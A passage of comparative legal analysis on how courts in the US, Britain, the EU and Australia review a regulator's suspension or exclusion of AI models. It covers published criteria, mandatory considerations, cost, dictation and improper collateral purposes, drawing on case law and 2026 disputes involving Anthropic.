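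The council then rewrote the guidance. In 2019 it promised to assess the likelihood of a company's distress and to designate the company only if the benefits justified the costs. In 2023 it removed both promises. Both times it published a proposal, took comments and gave its reasons. The council could have designated MetLife under something like its 2023 approach if it had first announced the change, although the court's ruling on costs might still have been an obstacle.

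A developer could not count on the same result. Collyer treated the council's guidance as the product of formal rulemaking because the public had commented on it, and she noted that MetLife had relied on it for years. She also said that even an informal interpretation would have required an explanation, but the footnote in the e-cigarette case has since made that less certain. MetLife's case also did not involve national security, where a judge might accept a much shorter explanation.

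### Published policy in Britain

Under British law, officials need a good reason to depart from a published policy, even if they do so openly, and they may not apply a secret policy in its place. In *Lumba v Home Secretary* (2011), the Home Office's published policy presumed that foreign prisoners awaiting deportation would be released at the end of their sentences. From 2006 to 2008, officials secretly applied the opposite policy and detained nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held the detention of two men unlawful, but awarded each only £1 because the Home Office could and would have detained them under the published policy anyway.

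*Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015) concerned an Indian student who had to prove that he had held £5,400 for 28 days but sent a bank statement covering only 22. Home Office instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing statements in a series before refusing, but his caseworker refused his application without doing so. The Supreme Court ruled for the student, although he had not known about the instructions when he applied. Lord Wilson treated the duty to follow policy as a separate principle, related to the protection of people's expectations but not dependent on them, so a British developer would not need to show that it had relied on an AI agency's criteria or even read them. The Court also decided for itself what the instructions meant, so an agency cannot avoid its policy by later giving the words an unusual meaning.

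The duty to follow published criteria has a limit, because officials must not apply a policy so rigidly that they stop using their judgment. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders and asked for a government investment grant. The ministry refused because its policy excluded items that cost less than £25 each, and the cylinders cost about £20. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with many applications will develop a policy so precise that it resembles a rule, provided officials still listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials applying an AI policy must therefore consider exceptions both for and against a developer, including when a model meets every published test but is plainly dangerous.

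Policy also has less force where officials are assessing a security risk. *Begum* (2021) concerned a woman who had joined Islamic State as a teenager and lost her British citizenship. The Home Secretary had a policy against removing citizenship if this would expose someone to a real risk of death or mistreatment. The Supreme Court criticised the Court of Appeal for treating that policy as a rule of law. The Home Secretary was responsible for judging whether removal would create that risk, and a court could intervene only on ordinary grounds such as irrationality.

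### The National Security and Investment Act

Section 3 of the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires ministers to publish a statement of how they expect to use their power to "call in" a deal for investigation, and to review that statement at least every five years. Under the Act, ministers can investigate the purchase of a company or asset and block it, reverse it or attach conditions. They could therefore stop a foreign buyer from acquiring an AI developer or the rights to a model, but the Act gives them no general power to take a model offline.

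The High Court considered the Act in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Farbey, 2024). LetterOne, an investment group whose Russian owners included people under sanctions, had bought Upp, a small broadband company in England. In December 2022 the minister ordered LetterOne to sell all its shares in Upp. LetterOne accepted there was a security risk but argued that milder conditions, such as outside audits, limits on the information it could see and government approval of directors, would have removed the risk.

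The published statement did not help LetterOne much. It covered threats to critical infrastructure, which Farbey thought plainly included fibre broadband. But it concerned only the decision to investigate, not how the minister would assess measures short of a forced sale. No other guidance existed, so the court had no published criteria on that question to hold the minister to. Farbey did treat the statement as useful for fairness, because it had helped LetterOne focus its first written arguments on the right issues. The company argued its case in writing three times and met officials twice, and she found the procedure fair.

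LetterOne also argued that the minister should have considered gentler powers in telecommunications and surveillance law. Farbey held that the choice of statute in a national security matter was "either non-justiciable or on the cusp of being so", meaning that a court could hardly review it. This weakens published criteria, which usually apply to only one power. If a British agency published strict conditions for suspending models under one Act, a minister might avoid them by using another Act that had none.

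Linklaters' *First ever appeal against an NSIA unwinding order* explains that Parliament left "national security" undefined in the Act to give ministers flexibility. LetterOne appealed over its lack of compensation and lost in the Court of Appeal in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). According to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*, the judges said a court must assess for itself whether an order is proportionate, but must give "special weight" to the minister's assessment.

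### Guidelines in the European Union

EU courts hold the Commission to its guidelines through the principle of equal treatment. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Commission had fined a cartel of insulated heating pipe makers, calculating the fines under guidelines it published after the infringement. The Court of Justice described such guidelines as rules of practice, not rules of law, but held that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing them. It can depart from them in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. Otherwise, it may also breach the legitimate expectations of the companies concerned.

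The pipe makers still lost because they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise the general level of fines, so they had no legitimate expectation that the old level would continue. The Commission is therefore more tightly bound when it decides a single case than when it revises its policy for everyone.

The Court has also set a limit like the one in *British Oxygen*. It held in *Kotnik* (2016), a case about Commission guidelines on state aid to failing banks, that the Commission could not give up its discretion by publishing guidelines and still had to examine exceptional circumstances.

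Under the Commission's AI guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the Commission applied those duties to a company that had used a tenth, it would have to explain why, and why it had not done the same to similar companies. The guidelines would help the company less if it argued that the Commission had misread the AI Act, because the Court of Justice decides what the Act means.

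### A suspension for a narrow safeguard bypass

Suppose a statute lets an agency suspend any AI model that creates a serious risk of cyberattacks. The agency announces that it will suspend a model only if someone finds a general bypass, a method that unlocks most of what the model's safeguards block. Later, a researcher finds a way to make one model write attack code for a single brand of internet router, and the agency suspends the model the same day. Anthropic made much the same distinction between narrow and general bypasses in June, but Commerce had not announced such a test.

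If the agency had put its test in a binding regulation, the suspension would be unlawful in all three systems until the agency amended the regulation. An American agency can sometimes amend a regulation without public comment in an emergency, so the developer might gain only a few days.

If the published test is merely guidance, an American court would first ask whether the agency had changed its position. The word "only" in the announcement helps the developer because it is the kind of clear commitment the e-cigarette companies could not find. If the suspension order never mentions the announcement, the agency is in the same position as MetLife's regulators and would probably lose, unless the court decided that the change-in-position test does not cover guidance. But the agency would probably win if it wrote that it had expected narrow bypasses to be harmless, that water companies use these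 routers to control their pumps, and that it had considered the developer's reliance. The developer might reply that it had spent millions of dollars on defences against general bypasses because of the announcement. That is better evidence of reliance than a belief about enforcement, though the agency need only weigh it. If the agency had acted under export control law, the developer could not make most of this argument, since Congress exempted those decisions from APA review.

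A British court would ask whether the agency had a good reason to depart from its announcement. The danger to water supplies would almost certainly count as one, though a wish to look firm after bad publicity would not. The court would give weight to the agency's assessment of the danger. The agency could also argue that, whatever it had announced, it was never entitled to refuse to consider a narrow but dangerous bypass. If it lost, it could still argue that the court should refuse a remedy because the agency would very probably have made the same decision anyway.

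In the EU, the developer's best argument would be that the Commission treated its competitors differently. If the same trick worked on three other models that the Commission had not restricted, the Commission would have to explain in its decision why it treated them differently. Anthropic's June tests of other models would have been good evidence for this argument. The developer could also argue that blocking questions about one brand of router would have been enough. This proportionality argument would be available even if the Commission had published no criteria.

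The agency could have avoided much of this by announcing that it would "normally" suspend a model only for a general bypass. An American developer would then have trouble showing that the agency had changed its position. In Britain and the EU, an agency would still have to explain why it was making an exception.

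## What must be considered before a model is suspended

A regulator can suspend a model even if it has never published criteria, but it has to make the decision itself and base it on legally relevant matters. It may lawfully overlook many things that a careful person would consider, so a developer who complains that it ignored hospitals or rival models has to show that the law required it to consider them.

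### How courts find a mandatory consideration

The leading Australian case is the High Court's 1986 decision in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Limited*. A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal claimants. The statute required him to comment on the harm a grant would do to other people, but he did not know how much of a valuable uranium deposit lay inside the land because the mining company had been vague about where the deposit was. The company later gave successive ministers the details, but the minister who approved the grant never saw them because his department left them out of his briefing.

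The High Court ruled against the minister, holding that a challenger can win on this ground only if the official failed to consider something he was bound to consider. If the statute does not list those matters, judges infer them from its subject-matter, scope and purpose. Parliament had told the commissioner to comment on harm to others, so the minister had to consider that harm using the latest information his department held. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister may rely on a summary instead of reading every paper. But if the summary omits a mandatory matter, the decision is unlawful unless the matter was too minor to affect the result. An official who suspended a model after reading a two-page briefing would risk a ruling that the suspension was unlawful if her staff had left out the developer's letter saying it had already blocked the attack.

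Most challenges of this kind fail, for reasons Justice Cooke gave in *CREEDNZ v Governor-General* (1981). New Zealand's ministers had used a new law to put a proposed aluminium smelter through a fast-track approval procedure, and an environmental group argued that they had ignored several of its consequences. Cooke wrote that it was not enough that many people, "including the court itself", would have weighed a matter. The statute had to require ministers to consider it, expressly or by implication. He accepted that some matters are so obviously material to a project that Parliament must have meant ministers to consider them directly, but the group still lost.

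The UK Supreme Court turned that allowance into a test in *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020). The transport secretary had adopted a national policy supporting a third runway, and campaigners argued that he had failed to take account of the Paris climate agreement, according to UKSC Blog. The Planning Act required him to have regard to the desirability of limiting climate change but did not mention the agreement. The court found that he had considered it and had reasonably used the targets already in British law as his guide. It also held that if a statute neither requires nor forbids considering a matter, an official may leave it out unless it is "so obviously material" that ignoring it would be irrational, according to Estates Gazette. Officials do not have to review every matter that might be relevant and record why they rejected it.

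American judges have more room to decide that an agency had to consider something, because they can ask whether it missed "an important aspect of the problem" without pointing to particular words in the statute. The Supreme Court limited this in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990). It refused to make the federal pension insurer weigh the policies behind bankruptcy and labour law, because agencies would then have to consider countless other statutes. An official who suspends a model over cyberattacks therefore probably does not have to consider competition policy. It would be much harder to justify ignoring a hospital whose software stops working the night the model is suspended, because the order itself causes that harm.

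### The duty to find out

An official must also inform herself about the matters she weighs. In 1976 voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. The education secretary, who could overrule a council that was acting unreasonably, ordered it to carry out the plan. The House of Lords ruled against him in *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976). Lord Diplock said a court should ask whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

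British courts apply this duty lightly. Distant relatives of Richard III argued that the justice secretary should have consulted more widely before letting archaeologists rebury the king in Leicester. The High Court rejected their claim in 2014, holding that courts will not interfere with how far officials inquire unless their choice is irrational. American law requires even less. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court said that agencies have no general obligation to conduct their own empirical studies.

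EU courts are stricter, especially on technical questions. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university had imported an electron microscope from Japan. The microscope was exempt from duty if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission decided that one did, relying on a group of experts whose advice it always followed. The Court of Justice held that where an institution has discretion, it must examine "carefully and impartially" all the relevant aspects, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. The Commission had breached all three duties. There was no evidence that the experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, and the university had not been able to explain its needs to them.

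A dispute over an AI model could easily depend on the same kind of question, since the Commission might have to decide whether a rival's model has equivalent hacking abilities. It could take advice from its scientific panel, but it would have to check that the panel had the right expertise and let the developer respond to the evidence.

These rules would have produced different results for Lutnick's June order. A British judge would ask whether he should have had his department's AI evaluators try the Amazon technique before he signed. If he had reason to think attackers might already be using it, he could reasonably have acted on Friday and tested over the weekend. An American judge would be less likely to require a test, but could still object if the order contradicted test results the department already had.

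According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of War also designated Anthropic without explaining in its record why its tests would miss hidden biases and backdoors. Michael had warned of both in his memorandum. The department tests each version of Claude before using it, with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compares the answers with those of people and other models.

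### The cost of a suspension

American law on whether agencies must consider cost comes mainly from *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The agency refused to consider cost in making that finding. It estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the quantifiable benefits of cutting those pollutants would be worth $4 million to $6 million a year.

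Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the agency had to consider cost before deciding whether to regulate, though it did not need a formal analysis that put a dollar figure on every advantage and disadvantage. Justice Elena Kagan dissented because the agency had considered cost later, when it set the emission limits, but she agreed that ignoring cost altogether would have been unreasonable.

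Scalia also wrote that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost", and gave harm to health as an example. When an AI model is suspended, the developer's lost revenue may be a small part of the harm. Under the June order, organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their own software lost access to it for two weeks. A regulator that counts the attacks a suspension prevents should also count those that defenders fail to stop without the model.

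Whether an agency must consider cost depends on the statute's wording. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the same agency could not consider cost when it set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". Section 3252 and FASCSA refer to measures "necessary to protect national security", which seems closer to the wording for air quality standards than to the wording behind the power plant rule. But under both laws the government must also consider whether less intrusive measures are "reasonably available", which is hard to judge without considering expense. The National Law Review reports that the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the delay and expense of a system-by-system review as a reason for a "clean break". If the department's expense counts, it is hard to see why its contractors' expense should not.

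Congress was more explicit in ECRA, whose statement of policy says that the United States should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. A court that inferred duties from a statute's purpose, as the Australian court did, could easily find one there. American courts usually use such statements to interpret a law but don't enforce them, and Congress has exempted most ECRA decisions from ordinary review anyway.

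### When someone else makes the decision

An official may consider other people's views but may not act under dictation, which means letting someone else make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for sand and gravel on farmland in Surrey. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to allow digging on protected land only if the agriculture minister did not object. Mr Justice Willis quashed the refusal because the housing minister, who could have given the objection great weight, had instead let the agriculture minister decide.

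In a parliamentary system this rule limits even the head of the government, as it did the premier of Quebec in *Roncarelli*. It is harder to apply in the United States, where the Constitution gives executive power to the President. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Kagan, then a law professor, argued that when Congress gives a power to an executive official, courts should presume that the President may direct its use. Peter Strauss disagreed, arguing in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that the President may oversee and dismiss officials, but the decision belongs to the official Congress named. Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have strengthened the President's power to dismiss officials, which makes it easier for him to get the decision he wants on either view.

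A presidential instruction cannot replace a finding that a statute requires from someone else. Under FASCSA, the head of the agency must consider the supplier's reply before deciding. The President might state a preferred outcome, but an order that fixed the outcome in advance would make the reply pointless. The closest American precedent is *Accardi*, in which the Attorney General could not dictate a decision that his own regulations gave to a board.

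The events of February 2026 show how hard it is to prove that a president dictated an agency's decision. Trump announced his directive about an hour before Hegseth announced his, but Hegseth had threatened the designation three days earlier and seems to have reached his own view. Other agencies were plainly following orders. The Treasury said it was acting "at the direction of" the President, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude the day after Trump's post, saying its use was "strictly prohibited". On March 2 the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it was working out how to comply rather than whether to.

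A British judge might well have quashed some of these decisions for that reason alone. Judge Lin ruled against several of the agencies on other grounds. A president who told agencies to stop using a model because it had leaked their data would probably be acting lawfully.

A department head can also dictate a decision to subordinates. Section 3252 required a joint recommendation from Hegseth's own officials, but he had already publicly told them to make the designation, so they had little room to recommend anything else.

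The problem of a decision-maker acting on someone else's instructions hardly arises under ECRA, because Congress gave the basic power to the President and the Commerce Secretary exercises it on his behalf. In the EU, the treaties forbid Commission members to take instructions from any government. If the Commission withdrew a model only because a member state demanded it, the developer would have a strong claim.

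### A checklist for a model suspension

The table applies these rules to five matters that a regulator would naturally consider. "Required" means a statute, a regulation or a general legal principle obliges the decision-maker to consider the matter. "Optional" means officials may consider it but need not, and "contested" means there is real legal support for both answers. The two procurement laws exclude a model only from government supply, and the ECRA column concerns a private licence letter like the one Anthropic received.

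| Matter | Section 3252 | FASCSA | ECRA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and likelihood of harm | Required: regulation on risk assessments | Required: officials must find a "significant" risk | Required in part: the regulation asks about the risk of diversion | Required: definition of "risk" and the duty of careful examination |
| Whether other models offer the same capability | Optional: no statutory duty to compare suppliers | Optional: no statutory duty to compare suppliers | Contested: statutory process for identifying emerging technologies | Required if the models are comparable: equal treatment |
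| Narrower measures | Required: statute | Required: statute | Contested: statement of policy | Required: proportionality |
| Effects on users and defenders | Contested: *Michigan v. EPA* | Contested: *Michigan v. EPA* | Contested: statement of policy | Required: proportionality |
| Chance to reply | Required unless urgent: Constitution | Required, but afterwards if urgent: statute | Contested: Constitution | Required, but afterwards if urgent: Article 94 |

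**Severity and likelihood.** The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the Commission has to consider both. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, the Commission would also have to ask how likely that is and how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do. The American procurement laws require a risk assessment but no numerical estimate, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a reasonable worry as enough.

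The test under ECRA is somewhat different. The regulation on military intelligence concerns the risk that an item will reach a prohibited user, not the damage that user might do. The section on emerging technologies, which Lutnick also cited, requires the Secretary to consider possible end uses and end users, and the lists of countries to which exports are already restricted. Lutnick did not have to limit his order to those countries, but he should at least have considered why a licence for Canada was necessary.

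A suspension achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another company. Under ECRA, officials must consider foreign development of a technology when they identify it for control, but they had not put Fable 5 through that process. Lutnick's lawyers could argue that the duty did not apply, while a challenger could argue that Lutnick had no right to use the section without following that process.

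A British case shows how a court might use this point even where no statute mentions it. In 2009 the Treasury ordered the UK's financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court set the order aside in 2013. A narrow majority found it irrational and disproportionate to single out one bank when the Treasury had identified a problem common to Iranian banks. A developer could make the same argument if a regulator suspended its model for a weakness that other models shared. The regulator might answer that it had to start somewhere, and this would be more convincing if the regulator was already investigating the other models.

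Narrower alternatives to suspending a hosted model include blocking one kind of request, limiting some functions to users who prove their identity, and capping the number of questions an account can send. The regulator does not have to choose any of these, but it should explain why they would not work. For example, it could say that the developer needs two weeks to train a filter and that criminals are already using the technique. If true, that explanation would satisfy most courts, and the regulator would also know to lift the order once the filter was ready.

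**Effects on users and defenders.** The government showed that it could consider the effects of withdrawal when it gave military offices 180 days to remove Claude. The June order, by contrast, took effect at once and mentioned no transition for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software. A delay would make no sense if the danger were immediate, but a regulator could still exempt hospitals or security teams for a few weeks. Under the FASCSA regulations, the council that recommends government-wide exclusions must consider the environment in which agencies use a product and whether anyone can reduce the risk. Those factors do not bind an agency head who acts alone, but a challenger could cite them as evidence of what a reasonable official considers.

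**A chance to reply.** FASCSA gives a supplier 30 days to respond to a proposed exclusion, except in urgent cases. Section 3252 and ECRA contain no equivalent for a developer, so the developer has to rely on the Constitution. American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much a better procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure. For AI models the risk of a mistake is often high, because the developer knows more about the model than the officials do. Michael's mistake about access to installed versions of Claude is an example.

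The D.C. Circuit applied this reasoning to a presidential order in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it before he decided. An American developer could argue that it deserves at least as much before losing the right to sell its model. Commerce would reply that nobody has a right to export, and that an attacker could do serious harm during that process. If a court accepted the urgency, the developer would instead claim a right to a prompt hearing after the suspension.

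## Which collateral benefits may count as reasons

An official who has considered everything the law requires may still want a ban for reasons of her own. Excluding or suspending a leading model could give the government leverage in a contract dispute and warn other developers to cooperate. It could help a domestic company or a favoured rival, or bring in revenue if the developer pays to have the order lifted. It would give safety researchers more time and might slow a race between developers. It might also save the jobs of workers the model was replacing, or please a foreign government that feared the model.

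Under a simple rule, none of these benefits would count toward meeting the statute's conditions for acting, but once the facts met those conditions, an official could consider the benefits when choosing a response if the statute allowed it. Courts in several countries support the first part of this rule. The second part covers fewer benefits than officials might hope, partly because a court may strike down an order issued for an improper reason even if the facts would have justified it.

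### The purpose of the power

In the early 1960s, the law required dairy farmers in south-east England to sell their milk to a marketing board, which paid a different price in each of eleven regions. The board paid them about 1.2 pence a gallon more than farmers in the lowest-paid region, but they argued that rising transport costs justified a gap of 3.5 pence. They could not outvote the other regions on the board, so they asked the agriculture minister to refer their complaint to a committee of investigation. He refused, claiming an "unfettered discretion". His officials had already told the farmers that if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect him to act on it.

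The refusal led to the House of Lords' decision in *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), the leading British case on improper purpose. Lord Reid wrote that Parliament must have granted the discretion so that the minister would use it "to promote the policy and objects of the Act". Parliament had set up the committee to protect people whom the majority on the board might harm. The refusal benefited the minister by sparing him an awkward report, but it defeated that protection.

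Lord Reid said the minister had much more freedom at the next stage. If the committee upheld the complaint, the Act let the minister change the scheme "if he thinks fit". The courts would not interfere if he then decided that other public interests outweighed the farmers' grievance. The committee later upheld the complaint, and the minister did not change the prices. The case therefore supports both halves of the simple rule, although the freedom at the second stage came from the wording of that Act.

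In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the official had no proper reason at all. Frank Roncarelli, who ran a restaurant in Montreal, had posted bail for about 380 fellow Jehovah's Witnesses, most of whom the police had arrested for distributing religious literature without a licence. Premier Maurice Duplessis wanted to stop the Witnesses' campaign, so he told the head of the Quebec Liquor Commission to cancel the restaurant's liquor licence and never grant another. The statute let the commission cancel a licence "at its discretion". Justice Ivan Rand wrote that no public power carries absolute discretion, and that the commission could cancel a licence only for reasons connected with the sale of liquor. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered Duplessis to pay Roncarelli about $33,000 personally.

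Duplessis seems to have believed that he was protecting the public, but that did not make his action lawful. Likewise, an AI regulator whose statute concerns only cyberattacks cannot use it to protect workers, even if she sincerely wants to help them. For example, she cannot suspend a translation model that threatens 50,000 jobs but cannot help anyone break into a computer, however many of those jobs the suspension would save.

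### When the danger is real but the motives are mixed

Cases are harder when a model is dangerous and the official also wants something else. Courts have developed several tests for these cases, and the choice of test can decide the outcome.

In *Thompson v Randwick Municipal Council* (1950), a council in suburban Sydney had the power to take land for a road it wanted to build, but it set out to take more than it needed and sell the rest at a profit to recover some of the cost. The High Court of Australia stopped it. The judges accepted that the council genuinely wanted the road, but held that an improper purpose invalidates a decision to take land if the council would not have tried to take the land without that purpose.

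English judges ask whether the improper purpose materially influenced the decision, which is easier to prove. In the mid-1980s the Inner London Education Authority paid for a publicity campaign about the government's limits on its spending. It had the power to inform the public but not to campaign, and it wanted to do both. The High Court ruled against it because its wish to persuade people had materially influenced the decision.

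*R v Lewisham London Borough Council, ex parte Shell UK* (1988) is the closest British parallel to the dispute over Claude. The council stopped buying Shell's products because companies in the Shell group did business in apartheid South Africa. Shell had broken no law. The court accepted that the council's stated aim, promoting good race relations in the borough, was proper. But the council also wanted to press Shell to leave South Africa, and the court held the whole boycott unlawful because the two aims could not be separated. The judges did not dispute that a council may choose its suppliers.

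EU courts require more from a challenger. In *Fedesa*, a case about livestock hormones, the Court of Justice said a measure is a misuse of powers only if its exclusive or main purpose was something other than the stated one, or if the institution was evading a prescribed procedure.

Suppose a regulator has good evidence that a model helps attackers, and an internal memo adds that suspending it would let a domestic company catch up. An English court would strike down the suspension if the hope of helping that company had materially influenced the decision. Under the Australian test, the developer would have to show that the regulator would not have suspended the model without that hope. An EU court would ask whether helping the domestic company was the main purpose, so the developer would probably lose unless the evidence of danger was weak.

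### American tests for mixed motives

American courts have no single test for which collateral benefits an official may consider. The strictest statement of the limits came in a 1971 dispute over a planned bridge across the Potomac in Washington. Representative William Natcher, who controlled the money for the city's new subway, refused to release it until the bridge went ahead. Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved the bridge. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges agreed that his approval would be invalid if he had based it even partly on Natcher's pressure. The subway was a real public benefit, but Congress had not told the Secretary to weigh it when deciding whether to build a highway through parkland.

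Later rulings are more lenient. In the census case, the Supreme Court held that officials may have unstated reasons as long as the stated one is genuine. When an agency gives several reasons and one is legally wrong, a court can still uphold the decision if it is confident that the agency would have acted on the others alone. The D.C. Circuit did this in 1989, after the Federal Communications Commission had abandoned a rule about fair coverage of controversial issues for both constitutional and policy reasons. The court found the policy reasons sufficient and did not decide the constitutional question.

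*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) applied similar reasoning to Congress. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on the app's 170 million American users and from secretly manipulating what they saw. TikTok argued that the aim of preventing manipulation targeted speech and tainted the law. The Supreme Court upheld the law on the data collection aim alone, because the record showed that Congress would have passed the same provisions for that reason.

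The decision helps a government that bans an AI model by statute for security reasons and also hopes to weaken a foreign competitor. It is less useful to a regulator acting under an existing statute, because Congress can choose any aim the Constitution allows, while a regulator must stay within the aims Congress chose. A regulator must also rely on the reasons in her order, so her lawyers can defend it on the lawful reason alone only if she gave that reason and treated it as sufficient.

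The Constitution can also defeat an order that has a sound legal basis. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), New York's financial regulator had found that insurance sold through the gun group broke state law. The group alleged that she had privately offered an insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, even though the insurance was illegal. An official who used a real security weakness as leverage to make a developer stop criticising the government would risk the same claim.

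### Leverage over Anthropic and a warning to others

The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause as evidence of the risk FASCSA covers. On that view, the department was not pursuing a collateral benefit. It would have been pursuing one if it had used the exclusion to make Anthropic sign. Signing would have been useful to the military, but FASCSA does not allow the government to exclude a supplier to get better contract terms.

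There is some evidence of that second motive besides Hegseth's February ultimatum. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and said he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought the record plausibly showed that the department would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. The government can answer that an official may press for a contract and still be worried about the risk.

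In California, Judge Lin concluded that officials also wanted to warn other companies. She thought that announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic. The posts contained little about the risk and a good deal about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "ideology", which weakens any defence that contractors needed to know quickly. The judge presumed that the audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. This was one of her reasons for treating the measures as an exercise of sovereign power over the industry.

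Ordinary procurement law supports the same conclusion. Federal regulations allow officials to debar a contractor only to protect the government, and expressly not to punish. Debarment may well deter misconduct by other contractors, and officials need not regret that effect, but they would have trouble defending a debarment imposed for that purpose.

The June order against Claude Fable 5 also raised suspicion of retaliation. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the earlier designation, and suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat and what companies had to do about it. Nobody has produced evidence that Lutnick wanted to improve the military's bargaining position, a motive that would have had nothing to do with exports.

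### The connection between a benefit and the decision

British planning law has the most detailed rules on which side benefits an official may count, because developers often offer something extra to win approval. In *Sainsbury's v Wolverhampton City Council* (2010), Sainsbury's and Tesco both wanted to build a supermarket on the same site. Sainsbury's controlled 86% of the land and Tesco controlled most of the rest. Tesco also had an interest in the Royal Hospital site about 850 metres away, where historic buildings needed expensive restoration. It offered to redevelop that site if the council chose its scheme, and the council approved in principle the compulsory purchase of Sainsbury's land.

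The UK Supreme Court ruled against the council by four votes to three. Lord Collins held that a benefit counts only if it has a real connection with the proposed development, one that is more than "fanciful or remote". The only connection between the hospital work and the supermarket on the other site was that Tesco had offered both together. He distinguished a 1988 case in which Westminster council had let the Royal Opera House build offices because the rents and sales would pay for improving the theatre. In that case, the offices and the theatre were part of one scheme.

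One of the dissenters, Lord Phillips, took a position close to the simple rule. He thought the hospital could not justify taking the land, but that the council could consider the hospital when choosing between two developers who each offered a good scheme. The majority rejected this. Lord Walker explained that a court should be stricter when a council takes one private owner's land for the benefit of another. Suspending a model to benefit a rival is similar, since the regulator would be taking business from one company and in effect handing it to another.

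In *Wright v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019), a company wanted to build a wind turbine on a farm in Gloucestershire and promised to give 4% of its turnover to a local community fund. The district council counted the promise in favour of granting permission. A resident, Peter Wright, objected, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with him, because the money could have paid for almost anything in the area and did not change how the turbine used the land. Lord Sales treated the offer as an attempt to buy planning permission. Government policy encouraged such funds, but that did not change the result.

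These cases concern approvals and compulsory purchases, so a British court would have to adapt them to a model suspension. Applying them to the terms on which a regulator lifts an order seems fairly straightforward. Anthropic announced on June 30 that it would report serious jailbreaks quickly and give government testers early access, and both commitments concern the danger that led to the suspension. Its promise of staff and computing power for joint research would count as a reason if the research dealt with safeguards on models like Fable 5. If a regulator instead asked the developer to pay 4% of its revenue into a national AI skills fund, the developer could cite *Wright* almost directly against the demand.

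### Side benefits in the mercury rule

American law has its own long dispute over side benefits, known as co-benefits or ancillary benefits. It began with the power plant rule that the Supreme Court reviewed in *Michigan v. EPA*, a case better known for its holding on cost.

The EPA issued the rule in 2012 to cut mercury and other hazardous emissions. It estimated these effects for a single year:

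| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | $9.6 billion |
| Direct benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants | $4 million to $6 million |
| Total benefits, including cuts in other pollutants | $37 billion to $90 billion |

The direct figure was small partly because the agency could put a monetary value on very little of the harm. It mainly counted the lower IQ of children whose mothers had eaten contaminated freshwater fish while pregnant. The other figure was much larger because the filters and scrubbers that plants would install to remove mercury and acid gases also remove sulphur dioxide and fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. Over 99.9% of the benefits the agency could value came from pollutants the rule did not target.

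The rule therefore cost at least 1,600 times its measured direct benefits, but with side benefits included, its total benefits were roughly four to nine times its cost. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the side benefits counted. The agency had not relied on them when it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", so under *Chenery* its lawyers could not use them to defend the finding.

Administrations have since disagreed about whether side benefits count. In 2016 the Obama administration's EPA reaffirmed the finding after considering cost, and counted the side benefits in an alternative analysis. In 2020 the first Trump administration withdrew the finding but left the emission limits in place. It argued that Congress had dealt with fine particles in another part of the Clean Air Act, with its own procedures, and that an agency should not use mercury regulation to avoid those procedures.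 The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023, relying mainly on the harm from the hazardous pollutants themselves, with cleaner air as further support. In early 2026 the second Trump administration repealed the EPA's tighter limits from 2024, which returned plants to the 2012 limits. The 2023 finding appears to remain in place, and the Supreme Court has still not decided whether side benefits can support such a finding.

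The argument for counting collateral benefits is that a rational regulator considers all the consequences of a decision. Justice Scalia's own opinion described cost broadly enough to include harm to health caused by the regulation, and it would be odd to count indirect harms but ignore indirect benefits. The argument against counting them is that, without a limit, an agency could regulate nearly anything by finding a small problem that Congress authorized it to address and using it to reach a large one outside its authority.

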